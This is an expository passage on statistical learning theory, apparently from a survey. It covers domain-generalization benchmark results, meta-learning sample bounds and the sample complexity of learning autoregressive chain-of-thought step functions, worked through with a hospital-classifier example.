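No method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three tuning procedures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider the third invalid for a real comparison because it tunes on the hidden domain, but such tuning explains some earlier successes. On Colored MNIST, IRM reached 70.2% accuracy against ERM's 58.5% when settings were tuned on the hidden domain. When they were tuned on the training domains, both reached about 52%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

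Held-out images from the training domains are a good guide if the hidden domain resembles those domains, as in the divergence bounds. Leaving out whole domains makes sense if all the domains are drawn from one population. Leaving out domains did worse here, but ERM's 3.2-point drop comes mostly from Colored MNIST, where its accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. A collection of four domains leaves only three for training, far too few for any of the theorems above to guarantee performance on the fourth. The benchmark also measures average accuracy, so it doesn't test whether min-max ERM keeps the risk below a ceiling in more domains.

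Later results have mostly been similar. *ERM++* (2023) tuned neglected details of ordinary ERM, such as training length and starting weights. It improved on earlier ERM results by over 5% with one standard network and over 15% with another, and beat the best special methods of the time on DomainBed's data. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared training objectives on motion-sensor data from phones. None was significantly better than ERM overall, and several were significantly worse in one of the two test settings. ERM++ came closest, with a gain of 0.8 points that could be due to chance.

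There are two reasons not to conclude that ERM solves the problem. First, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated and may be too easy for large models, possibly because the models' original training data included similar pictures. Second, ERM clearly loses when a misleading signal is strong. The method in *Distributionally Robust Classification* beat it by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, where the backgrounds of bird pictures mislead the classifier, and by 49.5 points on CelebA, a set of faces. However, that method also had a small number of unlabelled examples from the target domain.

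A hospital service can test a finished classifier on 59 hospitals drawn at random from the population and not used for training. If the classifier's true error is below the ceiling at all 59, the service can be 95% confident that it is below the ceiling at 95% or more of the population, because a classifier that failed at more than 5% of hospitals would pass with probability at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. About 1,550 labelled records from each hospital are enough to estimate all 59 error rates to within 5 points at once, with 95% confidence. Both statements hold together with at least 90% confidence. Training with a guarantee took 294 hospitals because the guarantee had to cover every checklist the service might have chosen.

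## Learning from many tasks how to learn the next one

The health service in the previous section had to send one finished classifier to hospitals that supplied no records. Suppose now that a new hospital can collect some records and train its own rule. If the other hospitals' records show which small class of rules tends to work, the new hospital can run ERM over that class instead of a huge one, and so needs fewer records.

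The field calls this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. Each hospital is a *task*, a domain that gets its own rule. The learner uses the earlier tasks to choose a hypothesis class, then uses the new task's examples to choose a rule from that class.

### A loss for a whole class

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a paper first published in 2000, set out the standard model. The learner starts with a family F of hypothesis classes. It receives m examples from each of n tasks, which come from a meta-distribution by two-stage sampling, and it outputs one class H from the family. The loss of a class is the risk of its best rule, averaged over new tasks:

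L(H) = the average of min R_D(h) over tasks D from the meta-distribution,

where the minimum is over all h in H. The learner can't compute L(H), so it uses the empirical version, L̂(H), which is the lowest empirical risk that H achieves on each of the n samples, averaged over the samples.

A low L(H) means that H contains a good rule for most new tasks, but that rule may still be hard to find, since the class of all possible rules also has a low loss. The family should therefore contain only small classes.

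For example, suppose the hospitals record 300 findings per patient, and the service believes that ten of them are enough at every hospital but doesn't know which ten. Each choice of ten findings gives a class of 59,050 checklists, and the family has about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ such classes. With ε = δ = 0.05, a hospital that searches all these classes using only its own data needs about 45,200 records, as calculated earlier, while one that knows the right ten findings needs about 11,740.

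Baxter proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every class in the family satisfies L(H) ≤ L̂(H) + ε, provided that

n ≥ (256/ε²) ln(8C₁/δ) and m ≥ (256/(nε²)) ln(8C₂/δ),

and that both numbers are at least 64/ε². C₁ measures the size of the family. It is the number of classes needed to approximate every class in F, when two classes count as close if their best rules have similar risks on most tasks. C₂ does the same for combinations of one class and n rules from it, one rule for each task.

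In a finite family, C₁ is at most |F| and C₂ is at most |F||H|ⁿ, where |H| is the size of the largest class. The number of examples per task is then of order

(ln|H| + ln|F|/n) / ε².

The tasks divide among themselves the examples needed to find the class, but each task needs its own full set of examples to choose its rule. For families in general, Baxter shows that ln C₂ is at least as large for n tasks as for one, and at most n times as large. So the bound on m never rises with the number of tasks, and at best falls like 1/n.

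The constant 256 makes the theorem useless for planning, but Hoeffding's inequality gives a better one for finite families. Suppose the service wants good rules only for the n hospitals that supplied records. It picks one class and a rule from it for each hospital, so it chooses among at most |F||H|ⁿ combinations, and the average error of each combination is an average over nm independent trials. The excess risk, averaged over the hospitals, is then at most ε if

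m ≥ (2/ε²) ( ln|H| + (ln|F| + ln(2/δ))/n ).

| Hospitals | Records needed from each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45,200 |
| 10 | 12,400 |
| 100 | 9,200 |
| Any larger number | at least 8,800 |

The last two figures are below 11,740 because the guarantee covers only the average over the hospitals. A single hospital can have an excess risk above 5 points.

A guarantee that covers new hospitals requires far more tasks. Applying the same inequality first to hospitals and then to records shows that L(H) ≤ L̂(H) + 0.05 holds for every class H once the service has about 36,400 hospitals with 8,800 records each.

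Baxter notes that a low average loss still allows a few bad tasks. If L(H) is 2%, at most 10% of new tasks have a best rule in H with an error rate of 20% or more.

### Sharing a representation

Choosing ten findings is a simple case of choosing a *representation*, a function that turns the raw input into a few useful numbers. Suppose each patient has 300 measurements, and every hospital can use the same five scores, each a weighted sum of the measurements. The hospitals share the 300 × 5 = 1,500 weights that define the scores. Each hospital's own rule is a halfspace in the scores, which adds six adjustable numbers, five weights and a cut-off. A hospital that learns alone needs a halfspace in all 300 measurements, which has 301 adjustable numbers.

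| Hospitals | Adjustable numbers per hospital, learning alone | Adjustable numbers per hospital, learning together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 301 | 306 |
| 10 | 301 | 156 |
| 100 | 301 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 301 | 7.5 |

Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023), in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, determined the VC dimension that corresponds to this count. For p measurements and k scores, the n rules together have VC dimension exactly n(p + 1) if n is at most k, and of order pk + kn if n is larger. Five hospitals therefore gain nothing from sharing five scores, because each could use one score as its own private rule. When there are more hospitals than scores, sharing restricts the rules and reduces the number of records needed. The excess risk, again averaged over the hospitals, is at most ε if each supplies on the order of (pk/n + k)/ε² records.

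Baxter obtained the same pattern for representations computed by a small neural network with W weights. For fixed ε and δ, the number of examples per task is of order k + W/n. If the network's units are on-off thresholds, a lower bound of the same form holds for every learner that must take its n rules from a single class in the family, so the result is tight for these learners up to a logarithmic factor.

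The number of tasks needed for good results on new tasks is at most of order W, but this bound may be much too pessimistic. Baxter couldn't prove that so many are necessary, and reports an experiment with Peter Bartlett that suggests they aren't. A network with several hundred thousand weights learned features from 400 Japanese characters, and those features were good enough to classify about 2,600 characters it had not seen.

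### The learning surface

The learning curve of a single domain depends only on m, but with many tasks the error depends on both n and m. *On the ERM Principle in Meta-Learning* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) calls the error as a function of n and m a *learning surface*. The paper studies *meta-ERM*, which outputs any class in the family that contains, for every sampled task, a rule that fits all m of its examples. It assumes the realizable case, where some class in the family has a loss of zero. The height of the surface at (n, m) is the expected loss of the worst meta-ERM on the worst meta-distribution.

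For a finite family of classes with finite VC dimension, the surface is at most of order

1/n + (log m)/m.

The two terms correspond to two ways a bad class can go undetected. The sample may contain no task that exposes it, or it may contain such a task but too few examples from it to show the problem. In the checklist example, each choice of ten findings defines a class. If a class has a loss above 5%, its best checklist must have an error rate above 2.5% at more than 2.5% of hospitals. With probability at least 97.5%, a sample of 1,819 hospitals includes such a hospital for every bad class. With 2,259 records from each hospital, those records then rule out every checklist in every bad class, again with probability at least 97.5%. This takes 4.1 million records in all, but a new hospital then needs only about 280 records instead of about 1,120, if the chosen class contains a perfect checklist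 for it.

Unless the family is trivial, no learner that must output a class from it can beat the 1/n term. Suppose two classes fit an easy task, and each also fits a hard task that the other doesn't. Let a new task be easy with probability 1 − 1/(n + 1), and otherwise be one of the hard tasks, the same one each time. Then all n sampled tasks are easy more than a third of the time, and the learner has to guess between the classes. If the class it picks doesn't fit the hard task, its average loss on new tasks is of order 1/n. More examples per task don't help, because both classes fit the easy task perfectly.

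### When a few examples per task are enough

The number of examples per task must grow without limit for the loss to reach zero in some families, while a small fixed number is enough in others.

A case of the second kind has ten classes, one for each of ten measurements. Each class contains the rules that flag patients above some cut-off on its measurement, and the cut-off may differ between hospitals. Suppose that the first measurement predicts the outcome perfectly everywhere, that the other nine are unrelated to it, and that half of all patients get worse. If the service draws two random records from a hospital, the probability is 1/4 that only one patient got worse and that this patient had the lower reading on the second measurement. In that case, no cut-off on that measurement can fit both records, which rules out the second class. With two records from each of 19 hospitals, the service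 eliminates all nine useless measurements with probability at least 96%. Those 38 records then identify the right class, though each hospital still needs dozens of its own records to find a good cut-off.

Two records are enough here because every set of records that a measurement can't explain contains a pair that it can't explain. Alon and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. For each class H in the family, they take all the sets of labelled examples that some class in the family fits but H doesn't, and find the smallest q such that each of these sets has a subset of at most q examples that H can't fit. The largest q over the family is its *dual Helly number*, named after Helly's theorem about convex sets. If it is finite, the loss of meta-ERM with q examples per task tends to zero as n grows. If it is infinite, for infinitely many values of m the loss of some meta-ERM stays at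 1/(m + 1) or above, however many tasks there are. A relaxed version, which considers only sets on which H has an error rate above ε, gives the m needed for a loss of at most ε.

The opposite case needs only two classes. In class A, exactly one ward of each hospital is dangerous, and a rule flags everyone in that ward. Class B contains the single rule that flags nobody. Suppose all hospitals have ℓ equally large wards and no patient ever gets worse. Class A is then wrong about at least 1/ℓ of the patients. But ℓ − 1 records always leave out some ward, and class A has a rule that flags only that ward and fits every record. Meta-ERM may therefore choose class A even with a million hospitals. If hospitals can have any number of wards, no fixed m is enough. (One number r between 0 and 1 can determine the dangerous ward at hospitals of every size, which keeps the VC dimension of class A at 2 or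 less.)

The condition is sensitive to small changes in the class. Aliakbarpour and colleagues point out that adding "flag nobody" to a class like A reduces the number of examples needed to expose a misfit from ℓ to 2, because the only misfits left are two dangerous wards or one ward with both outcomes.

Their main result is that k + 2 examples per task are enough for halfspaces in k shared scores. With k + 1, the records never provide evidence against any representation, because a halfspace in k dimensions can fit any labelling of k + 1 points in general position. Their learner picks the representation under which the fewest hospitals have records that no halfspace fits. This works because each hospital can be thought of as drawing a large sample and then revealing a random k + 2 of its records. If the representation is poor for that hospital, the large sample almost certainly contains k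 + 2 records that no halfspace fits, and sometimes those are the ones revealed.

They are rarely exactly those, so the number of tasks is enormous. It is of order

pk² (ln(1/ε)/ε)^(k+2).

For ten measurements, two scores and ε = 0.05, with the unknown constants set to 1, this comes to about 500 million hospitals with four records each. If each hospital instead supplies on the order of k ln(1/ε)/ε² records, about 2,400 here, the number of hospitals needs to be only of order p.

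The learner that achieves this keeps all the old records instead of outputting a representation. It adds the new hospital's records and learns rules for all n + 1 hospitals together. The new hospital is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected error equals the average error, which the bound for a fixed list of tasks already controls. But the new hospital needs access to all the other hospitals' records.

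### A family that set theory cannot settle

These results assume a finite family, and Alon and colleagues show that infinite families can go wrong in an unusual way. In their example, the inputs are the real numbers from 0 to 1, and each rule flags exactly one number. For every finite set of numbers, the family has a class containing the rules that flag its members. Each task is a single number that should be flagged. The learner sees n such numbers and must output a finite set that probably contains the next one. The numbers come from some finite set, but it may have billions of members, so outputting only the numbers already seen isn't enough.

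If the inputs were whole numbers, the learner could output every whole number up to the largest it had seen. After n observations, the next number is larger than all of them with probability at most 1/(n + 1). This works because only finitely many whole numbers come before any given one. No ordering of the real numbers has that property, but under the continuum hypothesis, which makes the real numbers the next size of infinity after the whole numbers, the ordering from the measurability example puts only countably many numbers before any given one. The learner finds the last observed number in this ordering, arranges the numbers before it in a list, and outputs the last number together with everything on the list up to the furthest observed number. Two observed numbers now determine the output instead of one, and the error still tends to zero.

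The learner must observe one more number for each further step up in the sizes of infinity. The family is therefore learnable if the size of the set of real numbers is finitely many steps above that of the whole numbers, and Alon and colleagues prove that otherwise it isn't. The standard axioms of set theory can't be used to prove which is the case. The proof reduces the question to a learning problem that Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues proved undecidable in 2019.

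In practice the difficulty is easy to avoid. A computer can store only finitely many numbers. Also, a learner that may output a class from outside the family can output the class of all one-number rules, which has VC dimension 1. Still, the theorem shows that no simple measure like the VC dimension can determine which infinite families are learnable by choosing a class from within them.

### A prior over priors

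PAC-Bayes bounds for a single task contain the divergence between the learned distribution over rules, Q, and a prior P chosen in advance. With many tasks, the learner can use the earlier ones to find a good prior. In 2014 Anastasia Pentina and Christoph Lampert introduced bounds for this setting. The user starts with a *hyper-prior* π, a distribution over priors. The data from all the tasks turn it into a *hyper-posterior* ρ, and each task i then has its own posterior Qᵢ. One version of the bound for n tasks with m examples each is

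average risk ≤ average empirical risk + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + Σ KL(Qᵢ‖P) + ln(2√(nm)/δ)) / (2nm) ),

where the sum is over the n tasks and averages over priors P drawn from ρ. The first divergence is a cost that all the tasks share, like ln|F| in the counting formula. The others are the costs of adapting to each task.

Suppose 100 hospitals supply 1,000 records each. With a generic prior, each hospital's divergence is 300, and the bound for a hospital that learns alone adds about 39 percentage points to its empirical risk at δ = 0.05. If a learned prior reduces each hospital's divergence to 20, and KL(ρ‖π) is 5, the bound for the 100 hospitals together adds 10 points.

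The bound for a new hospital has a further term, √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ), where n counts hospitals instead of records. Here this term is 23 points, and it would still be 17 if the hyper-posterior equalled the hyper-prior. The information-theoretic bound of Filatrella and colleagues also has one term for the tasks and another for the examples within them.

The square-root bound is loose when the empirical risk is close to zero. A sharper *fast-rate* bound then shrinks like 1/(nm). In the example, if the rules make no mistakes on the records, it guarantees an average risk of at most 2 points instead of 10. Until recently, such bounds required every task to have the same number of examples. Suppose one hospital has 10,000 records and 99 others have 100 each. If every hospital counts equally, a mistake on a record from a small hospital weighs a hundred times as much as one from the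 large hospital. The average error is then no longer proportional to the total number of mistakes, and the usual proof fails.

Hossein Zakerinia and Lampert gave fast-rate bounds for such cases in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (2025). They also point out that the service has to decide which average it wants. The large hospital makes up half of the total if every patient counts equally, but 1% if every hospital does.

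Aliakbarpour and colleagues note that work of this kind typically bounds the error of a particular algorithm on particular data. It doesn't determine how many tasks and examples a given family requires.

### Tasks that do not come from one fixed source

Baxter states explicitly that the guarantees depend on tasks having a probability distribution. The bounds for a fixed list of tasks don't need this assumption, so the service can use them for hospitals that already supply records, however it selected those hospitals. Without the assumption, the step to the next task fails. If an adversary can choose the next task, the argument with easy and hard tasks gives a much worse result than 1/n, because all n earlier tasks can be easy and the next one can be the hard task that the learner's class doesn't fit.

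Weaker assumptions can be enough, and Pentina and Lampert considered two in *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks* (2015). In the first, the tasks come from one source but depend on one another, as they might if the service opened hospitals one after another in neighbouring towns. A PAC-Bayes bound still holds, but the effective number of tasks is smaller. For instance, if only consecutive tasks are related, the service can take every second hospital and calculate its guarantee from 50 independent tasks instead of 100 dependent ones. In the second, the source changes over time, but in a consistent way. A class that suited the early tasks may not suit later ones, so the learner looks for a good procedure for carrying knowledge from one task to the next.

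A small change in the source can increase the loss only by a limited amount. If 90% of new hospitals come from the old population and 10% from somewhere else, a class with a loss of 2% on the old population has a loss of at most 11.8% on the new mixture. The class may still be useless for every hospital of the new type.

Tasks may also differ in kind from the start. If children's hospitals need a different set of ten findings from other hospitals, no class in the family suits both. The bounds remain valid, but the loss of the best class may be high. Baxter observes that tasks are related if a class in the family works for all of them, so whether they are related depends on the family. A richer family, such as one with 20 findings per class, could cover both kinds of hospital, but it would require more tasks to choose the class and more records at each new hospital.

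The service can test for this by leaving some hospitals out when it chooses the class. Each held-out hospital then trains a rule from the chosen class on part of its records and measures the error on the rest. With 95% confidence, the average error measured at 100 held-out hospitals is within 14 percentage points of the average for the population of hospitals they came from. If the children's hospitals do much worse than the others, the service should probably learn a separate class for them.

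## Splitting a task into subtasks

In the previous section, the learner spread the work of finding a good hypothesis class over many tasks. A single hard task can also have useful structure if its answer comes from a chain or tree of easier steps. For example, a hospital could ask its doctors to record their intermediate judgements as well as the outcome. These extra labels take effort to collect, and depending on the task they can reduce the number of records needed, the computing time, both or neither.

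### A tree of small functions

*Hierarchical Learning of Boolean Functions* (Suppes and Takahashi, 1996) gives an early calculation of how many examples a learner saves when a task is split into subtasks. The learner must learn a yes-or-no function of n findings perfectly from examples. If the function can be anything, the learner has to see all 2ⁿ combinations, which is 256 for eight findings.

Now suppose the function is a tree. Four small functions each combine two findings, two more combine their outputs in pairs, and a last one gives the answer. Each small function has four possible inputs. If a teacher supplies the correct output at every node, 7 × 4 = 28 trials are enough, or 4(n − 1) for n findings. If the learner can also choose the inputs and learn all the functions at one level at once, 12 trials are enough, or 4 log₂n. When the trials are random and can repeat, the expected number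 is about 58 if the learner uses the tree and learns one function at a time, and about 1,570 without the tree.

A badly chosen tree adds more trials than it saves. Suppes and Takahashi give a tree of seven functions on only two findings, which takes 28 trials, although the learner could see all four combinations of those findings directly.

The saving also requires practice at every level of the tree. Patients' findings are inputs only to the bottom functions, and the upper functions receive the outputs of the lower ones. If all seven functions mean "both present" and each finding is independently present in half of patients, only one patient in 256 gives the top function two positive inputs. Suppes and Takahashi describe a case where sampling only at the bottom makes the number of trials exponential again. A PAC guarantee is easier to meet than perfect learning, since an error on one patient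 in 256 is below most values of ε.

### One step function, applied many times

Language models often write out intermediate steps, a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) model this with a single *step function* f, which reads a string of symbols and adds one symbol to the end. After T rounds, the last symbol is the answer. In a hospital, f would read a patient's record and add a yes-or-no note, then read the record with that note and add another, and so on until the T-th note, which is the flag.

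The theory covers the realizable case, where some step function f in the class produced all the data. The hospital has either only the final answers or all the steps, and in both cases it wants to get the final answers right. Each f determines one map from records to answers, so there are at most as many maps as step functions. If the class is finite, the usual realizable formula therefore applies to both kinds of data, and it doesn't depend on the length of the chain.

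For infinite classes, seeing the steps as well as the answers can make a large difference. Suppose a hospital has 99 equally large wards, and patients get worse exactly if their ward is dangerous. The step function first lists each ward as safe or dangerous, then copies the entry for the patient's ward. The hospital can learn the whole list from one full chain, but only one entry from each answer. With 50 answers, it has to guess about at least 49 wards, so it should expect to misjudge about a quarter of its patients or more. Yet the class of step functions has VC dimension 1, provided that each function writes "safe" whenever the notes so far differ from its own list.

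Joshi and colleagues prove that when a learner sees only the final answers, the sample size it needs grows at most in proportion to dT, where d is the VC dimension of the step functions and T is the number of steps, and that some classes require this rate of growth. For d = 10 and T = 100, there is a class for which any learner with fewer than 500 answers can have an error rate of at least 25%, with probability at least 80%. When the learner also sees all the intermediate steps, the sample size grows only like d log T.

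The proof counts the strings on which the behaviour of f matters. If the training data include all the steps, m chains contain mT such strings. If they include only the answers, the hidden notes are unknown, so f might be applied to any of about 2ᵀ continuations of each record. By Sauer's lemma, the logarithm of the number of ways the class can behave on these strings is at most of order d log(mT) with all the steps and d(T + log m) with answers only.

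All these bounds rely on f being the same at every step. Joshi and colleagues contrast this with a 2023 model by Eran Malach, which allows a different function at each step. The learner must then find T functions, and the sample size has to grow linearly with T even if the learner sees every step.

### Removing the length of the chain

When the learner sees only answers, the way the sample size grows with T depends on the class. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that every standard growth rate between constant and linear, such as √T, occurs for some class. They also prove that no quantity like the VC dimension can determine, for all classes, whether the growth is slower than linear.

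With all the steps, they removed T from the bound and replaced it with a factor d*, the *dual VC dimension*. This is the VC dimension after rules and inputs swap roles, and it can be exponentially larger than d. If d and d* are both 10 and all constants are 1, the new bound is smaller than the old one only for chains of more than 10²² steps.

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) also removes the extra factor. For yes-or-no notes, the sample size is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, the same as for learning a single label, even though one wrong note makes the whole chain count as wrong.

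Li's learner is the one-inclusion graph with whole chains in place of labels. If two step functions produce different chains for the same patient, then at the first note where the chains differ, both functions have the same input string, so they disagree on that single string. Li uses this to show that the VC dimension d of the step functions limits the graph's density for chains as tightly as it does for single notes. With m training chains, the expected share of new chains containing any mistake is then at most d/(m + 1), regardless of chain length. For d = 11 and m = 1,000, that is 1.1%. If there are more than two symbols, a multiclass dimension replaces d.

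ERM doesn't always do so well. Li's baseline, a natural version of ERM, picks at random among all the rules that reproduce every training chain. In a small example of the problem, there are 1,024 diagnosis codes, numbered in binary with ten digits. Each rule flags at most one code as dangerous, and the true rule flags none. Each prompt lists the 512 codes that have a 1 in a particular digit, so there are ten possible prompts, and the chain labels the codes one by one.

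Each list in the training data rules out every code on it. If five lists are still missing, 32 codes remain possible, and half of them are on any given missing list. A random choice among the remaining rules therefore gets a missing list wrong almost half the time. If the lists are equally common, the expected error rate after ten examples is about 16%. With 20-digit codes and lists of 524,288 codes, it is about 30%. A learner that flags no code until it has seen a dangerous one makes no mistakes. Li proves that random ERM can need on the order of (d log T)/ε examples, so the log T factor in the bound of Joshi and colleagues cannot be removed for ERM in general.

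Voting removes it, as it removes the extra logarithm for single labels. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) trains several rules on random subsamples of the chains and, at each step, adds the note that most rules choose. The rules may err at different steps, as long as most are right at each one. A chain of T steps needs log₂(2T/δ) rules, rounded up. For δ = 0.05, that is 16 rules for a thousand steps and 26 for a million. The method needs only ordinary training, whereas the one-inclusion graph has to be rebuilt for every new patient. The voting method's sample size has the optimal order for yes-or-no notes, and is larger by at most a factor of log k when notes are chosen from k symbols.

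The table shows the orders of magnitude for d = 10, T = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, with every constant set to 1 and natural logarithms.

| Data and learner | Sample size | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, any ERM method | (dT ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε | about 599,000 |
| All steps, any ERM method | (d ln T ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε | about 4,200 |
| All steps, one-inclusion graph or vote | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε | about 260 |

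### Running parities

Parity is a standard example of a task that is easy when split into steps. Suppose there are 20 findings, each present in half of patients independently of the others, and a patient gets worse exactly if they have an odd number of the findings in some secret set. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets. The chain goes through the findings in order, and each step records whether the patient has an odd number of the secret set's findings so far.

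One answer halves the number of possible sets, to 524,288. A full chain rules out many more because, for each finding the patient has, the running parity changes exactly when that finding is in the set. A typical patient has ten of the 20 findings, so one chain shows whether each of those ten is in the set and leaves 1,024 possible sets.

The next table shows how many records are enough to identify the set with 95% probability. In the noisy rows, each answer or note is independently wrong with 10% probability.

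| Findings | Noise | Answers only | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 25 | 9 |
| 300 | none | 305 | 13 |
| 20 | 10% | 76 | 49 |
| 300 | 10% | 946 | 71 |

Without noise, learning from answers takes more records but little computing. Each answer gives a linear equation modulo 2, with one unknown per finding, and a computer can solve 305 such equations almost instantly.

With 300 findings, 946 noisy answers still contain enough information to identify the set. But solving the equations means adding them together, and the errors accumulate until the result is useless. Nobody knows an efficient method for large problems of this kind, and checking all 2³⁰⁰ sets is impossible. If the records include all the steps, the computer can treat each finding separately. It takes the patients who have the finding, counts how often the note changed at that point, and chooses the majority result.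 Learning from noisy answers alone takes 13 times as many records, but the difference in computation is far larger, with about 10⁹⁰ sets to check instead of 300 simple counts to make.

The benefit also depends on the domain. If every patient has at most one finding, the answer already contains everything in the notes, and the steps add nothing. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure the value of the steps on a given domain. For each rule whose answers are wrong more than a share ε of the time, they take the probability that all its notes and its answer agree with the truth. The *CoT information*, I, is the lowest value of minus the logarithm of this probability. It replaces ε in the realizable formula:

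m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / I.

Suppose the bad rule that is hardest to rule out gives a wrong answer for 1% of patients but a wrong note for half of them. Then I is 0.69 instead of 0.01, and the hospital needs about 1/70 as many records. In simulations with two kinds of step-by-step rule, the number of examples needed was close to what the theory predicts.

The formula can also fail to show a gain from the notes. In the parity example, a set that differs from the true one by a single finding produces the right notes for half of all patients. The formula treats every wrong rule as if it were as hard to rule out as the hardest one, so it gives 25 records for 20 findings, the same as for answers only, although nine are enough.

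### Steps that make the search feasible

Finding a step function that fits m full chains of T steps each is the same problem as fitting mT ordinary examples, each of which pairs a string with its next symbol. If fitting those examples is easy, learning from chains is easy too. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) traces the principle to work by Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan in 1988.

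The main example in the 2025 paper is a step function that adds up weights for the last k symbols and writes 1 if the total passes a threshold. With full chains, linear programming finds suitable weights. With answers only, on the order of k² examples are enough for any T, because there are at most 2^(O(k²)) different functions of this kind. The main difficulty is computational, since no algorithm can learn from answers only in polynomial time unless small threshold circuits are also easy to learn, which would break widely used encryption such as RSA.

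The same paper constructs step functions that simulate any short program, with a chain that records each move of the computation. The number of examples needed depends on the program's length and grows at most logarithmically with its running time, so a short program can be learned from relatively few examples even if it runs for a very long time. Training on full chains takes computation polynomial in the running time.

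Language models choose their symbols at random, so the same prompt can produce different chains. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) gives a polynomial-time method for learning a class of randomised step functions with k weights. The method needs on the order of k² full chains, ignoring logarithmic factors, and this number grows only logarithmically with T. It produces a generator whose distribution over chains is close to the true one.

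### Training level by level

Another way to use steps is to train a model one level at a time, from easy inputs to hard ones. *An Entropy-Based Model for Hierarchical Learning* (Asadi, 2023) does this for numerical inputs and labels, with the inputs divided into L levels by size. The target function is smooth, so it is almost a straight line near zero. The first level of the model learns the function on the smallest inputs, and each further level learns the correction for the next size. An input of level k passes through only the first k levels of the model.

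With m examples, the bound on the expected error for this method is

(4/(B√m)) · Σ γₖ ρₖ √(ln|W₁| + … + ln|Wₖ|),

and the corresponding bound for ERM, which trains all the levels at once, is

(1/√m) · (Σ ρₖ) · √(ln|W₁| + … + ln|W_L|).

The sums run over the L levels. Wₖ is the set of weights available at level k, ρₖ is the largest correction that level can make, and γₖ is the size of its inputs relative to the largest inputs. B is a number below 1 that depends on the target function and on how common inputs of each size are.

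The first bound can be smaller because it scales down the corrections for small inputs and counts only the weights that those inputs pass through. In Asadi's example, with 20 levels and a largest input ten times the smallest, the sums alone cut the number of examples to about a quarter of what the ERM bound requires.

This comparison leaves out the 4 and the B. The 4 multiplies the number of examples by 16, so the new bound requires about four times as many as the ERM bound. If the density of inputs falls like 1/x², B is at most 0.11 in this example, which multiplies the number by at least another 80. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't show which method learns faster. The saving in computing is clearer, since with the same density an average input passes through only about seven of the 20 levels.

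### Errors, mixed sources and missing steps

Small errors accumulate along a chain. If each step is right 99% of the time, given that the earlier ones were, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only 37% of the time. For the whole chain to be right 95% of the time, each step needs an error rate of about 0.05%. The guarantees for full chains account for this because they count a chain as wrong if any note in it is wrong, but per-step accuracy does not. After the first wrong note, the step function's input is a string that no correct chain contains, and the theory does not limit its next output.

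*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) studies learning when an adversary chooses the patients one by one. Here too, the learner can learn from the first wrong note in each wrong chain, because it then sees the correct one. It can therefore make at most as many mistakes on whole chains as on single steps, however long the chains are. For some simple classes, such as temperature cut-offs, however, an adversary can force an unlimited number of mistakes even on single steps.

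One remedy for accumulating errors is to check each step before going on to the next. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) trains a verifier to do this for generators that write a correct next step with at least some fixed probability. If that probability is one half, a chain of 20 steps is entirely correct about once in a million attempts without checking. With a perfect verifier and up to ten tries per step, the chain fails at most 2% of the time. A real verifier will sometimes accept a wrong step, and those errors also accumulate.

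The class may also contain no rule that reproduces the decomposition. Suppose one rule writes every note correctly but gets the final answer wrong for 10% of patients, while another gets an early note wrong for everyone but always gives the right answer. ERM on full chains picks the first rule, because it gets fewer chains wrong. The agnostic version of the problem compares error rates on answers, so a learner that minimises wrong chains can fail to come close to the lowest answer error rate in the class.

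Combining steps from several sources can make learning hard, even when every source is correct. Suppose two doctors always reach the same conclusions by different routes, and each annotates a different part of the patient population. The hospital can train one rule on each doctor's chains, but each rule is reliable only for that doctor's part of the population, and the hospital may not be able to tell which rule to use for a new patient. In their 2026 paper, Joshi and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that learning from such a mixture can be computationally infeasible, even though it is easy with either doctor's chains for all patients. If the hospital can accept two candidate answers, it can apply both rules, and one answer will usually be right. It can also avoid the problem by choosing which doctor annotates which patients as training goes on, in which case the number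 of chains needed from each doctor doesn't depend on ε.

Missing steps matter most when every record lacks the same ones. If half the records, chosen at random, have no chains and the rest have full ones, the hospital can discard the incomplete half and collect twice as many records. If every record lacks the same j notes, the learner has to allow for 2ʲ ways of filling them in. The counting argument of Joshi and colleagues then gives a sample size of order d(j + log T), ignoring ε and δ, so the sample size grows linearly with j. Li leaves open the optimal sample size when chains are partial or contain errors.

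In all these results, the new prompts come from the same domain as the training prompts. A step function trained on chains of 100 steps has no guarantee on longer chains, even though the sample size doesn't depend on the length. Similarly, if training of Asadi's model stops after level k, its predictions are useful for inputs up to that size, but the bound doesn't cover larger ones.

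## Extrapolating to levels never observed

More chains of the same length wouldn't guarantee that a step function is correct on longer ones. In their July 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues work out when the correct labels on one part of the inputs can determine the labels on the rest. The learner sees every label in a region that grows level by level, with no random sampling, and must eventually label all inputs correctly.

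### Regions that grow

Suppose a hospital has an endless list of diagnosis codes, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each either dangerous or safe. Each code is an input, and a rule flags some of them. A *nested hierarchy* is a sequence of finite regions X₁ ⊂ X₂ ⊂ X₃ ⊂ …, each larger than the one before, that together contain every input. In the simplest hierarchy, X_k contains the codes from 1 to k. Other hierarchies might order patient histories by length or exam questions by difficulty.

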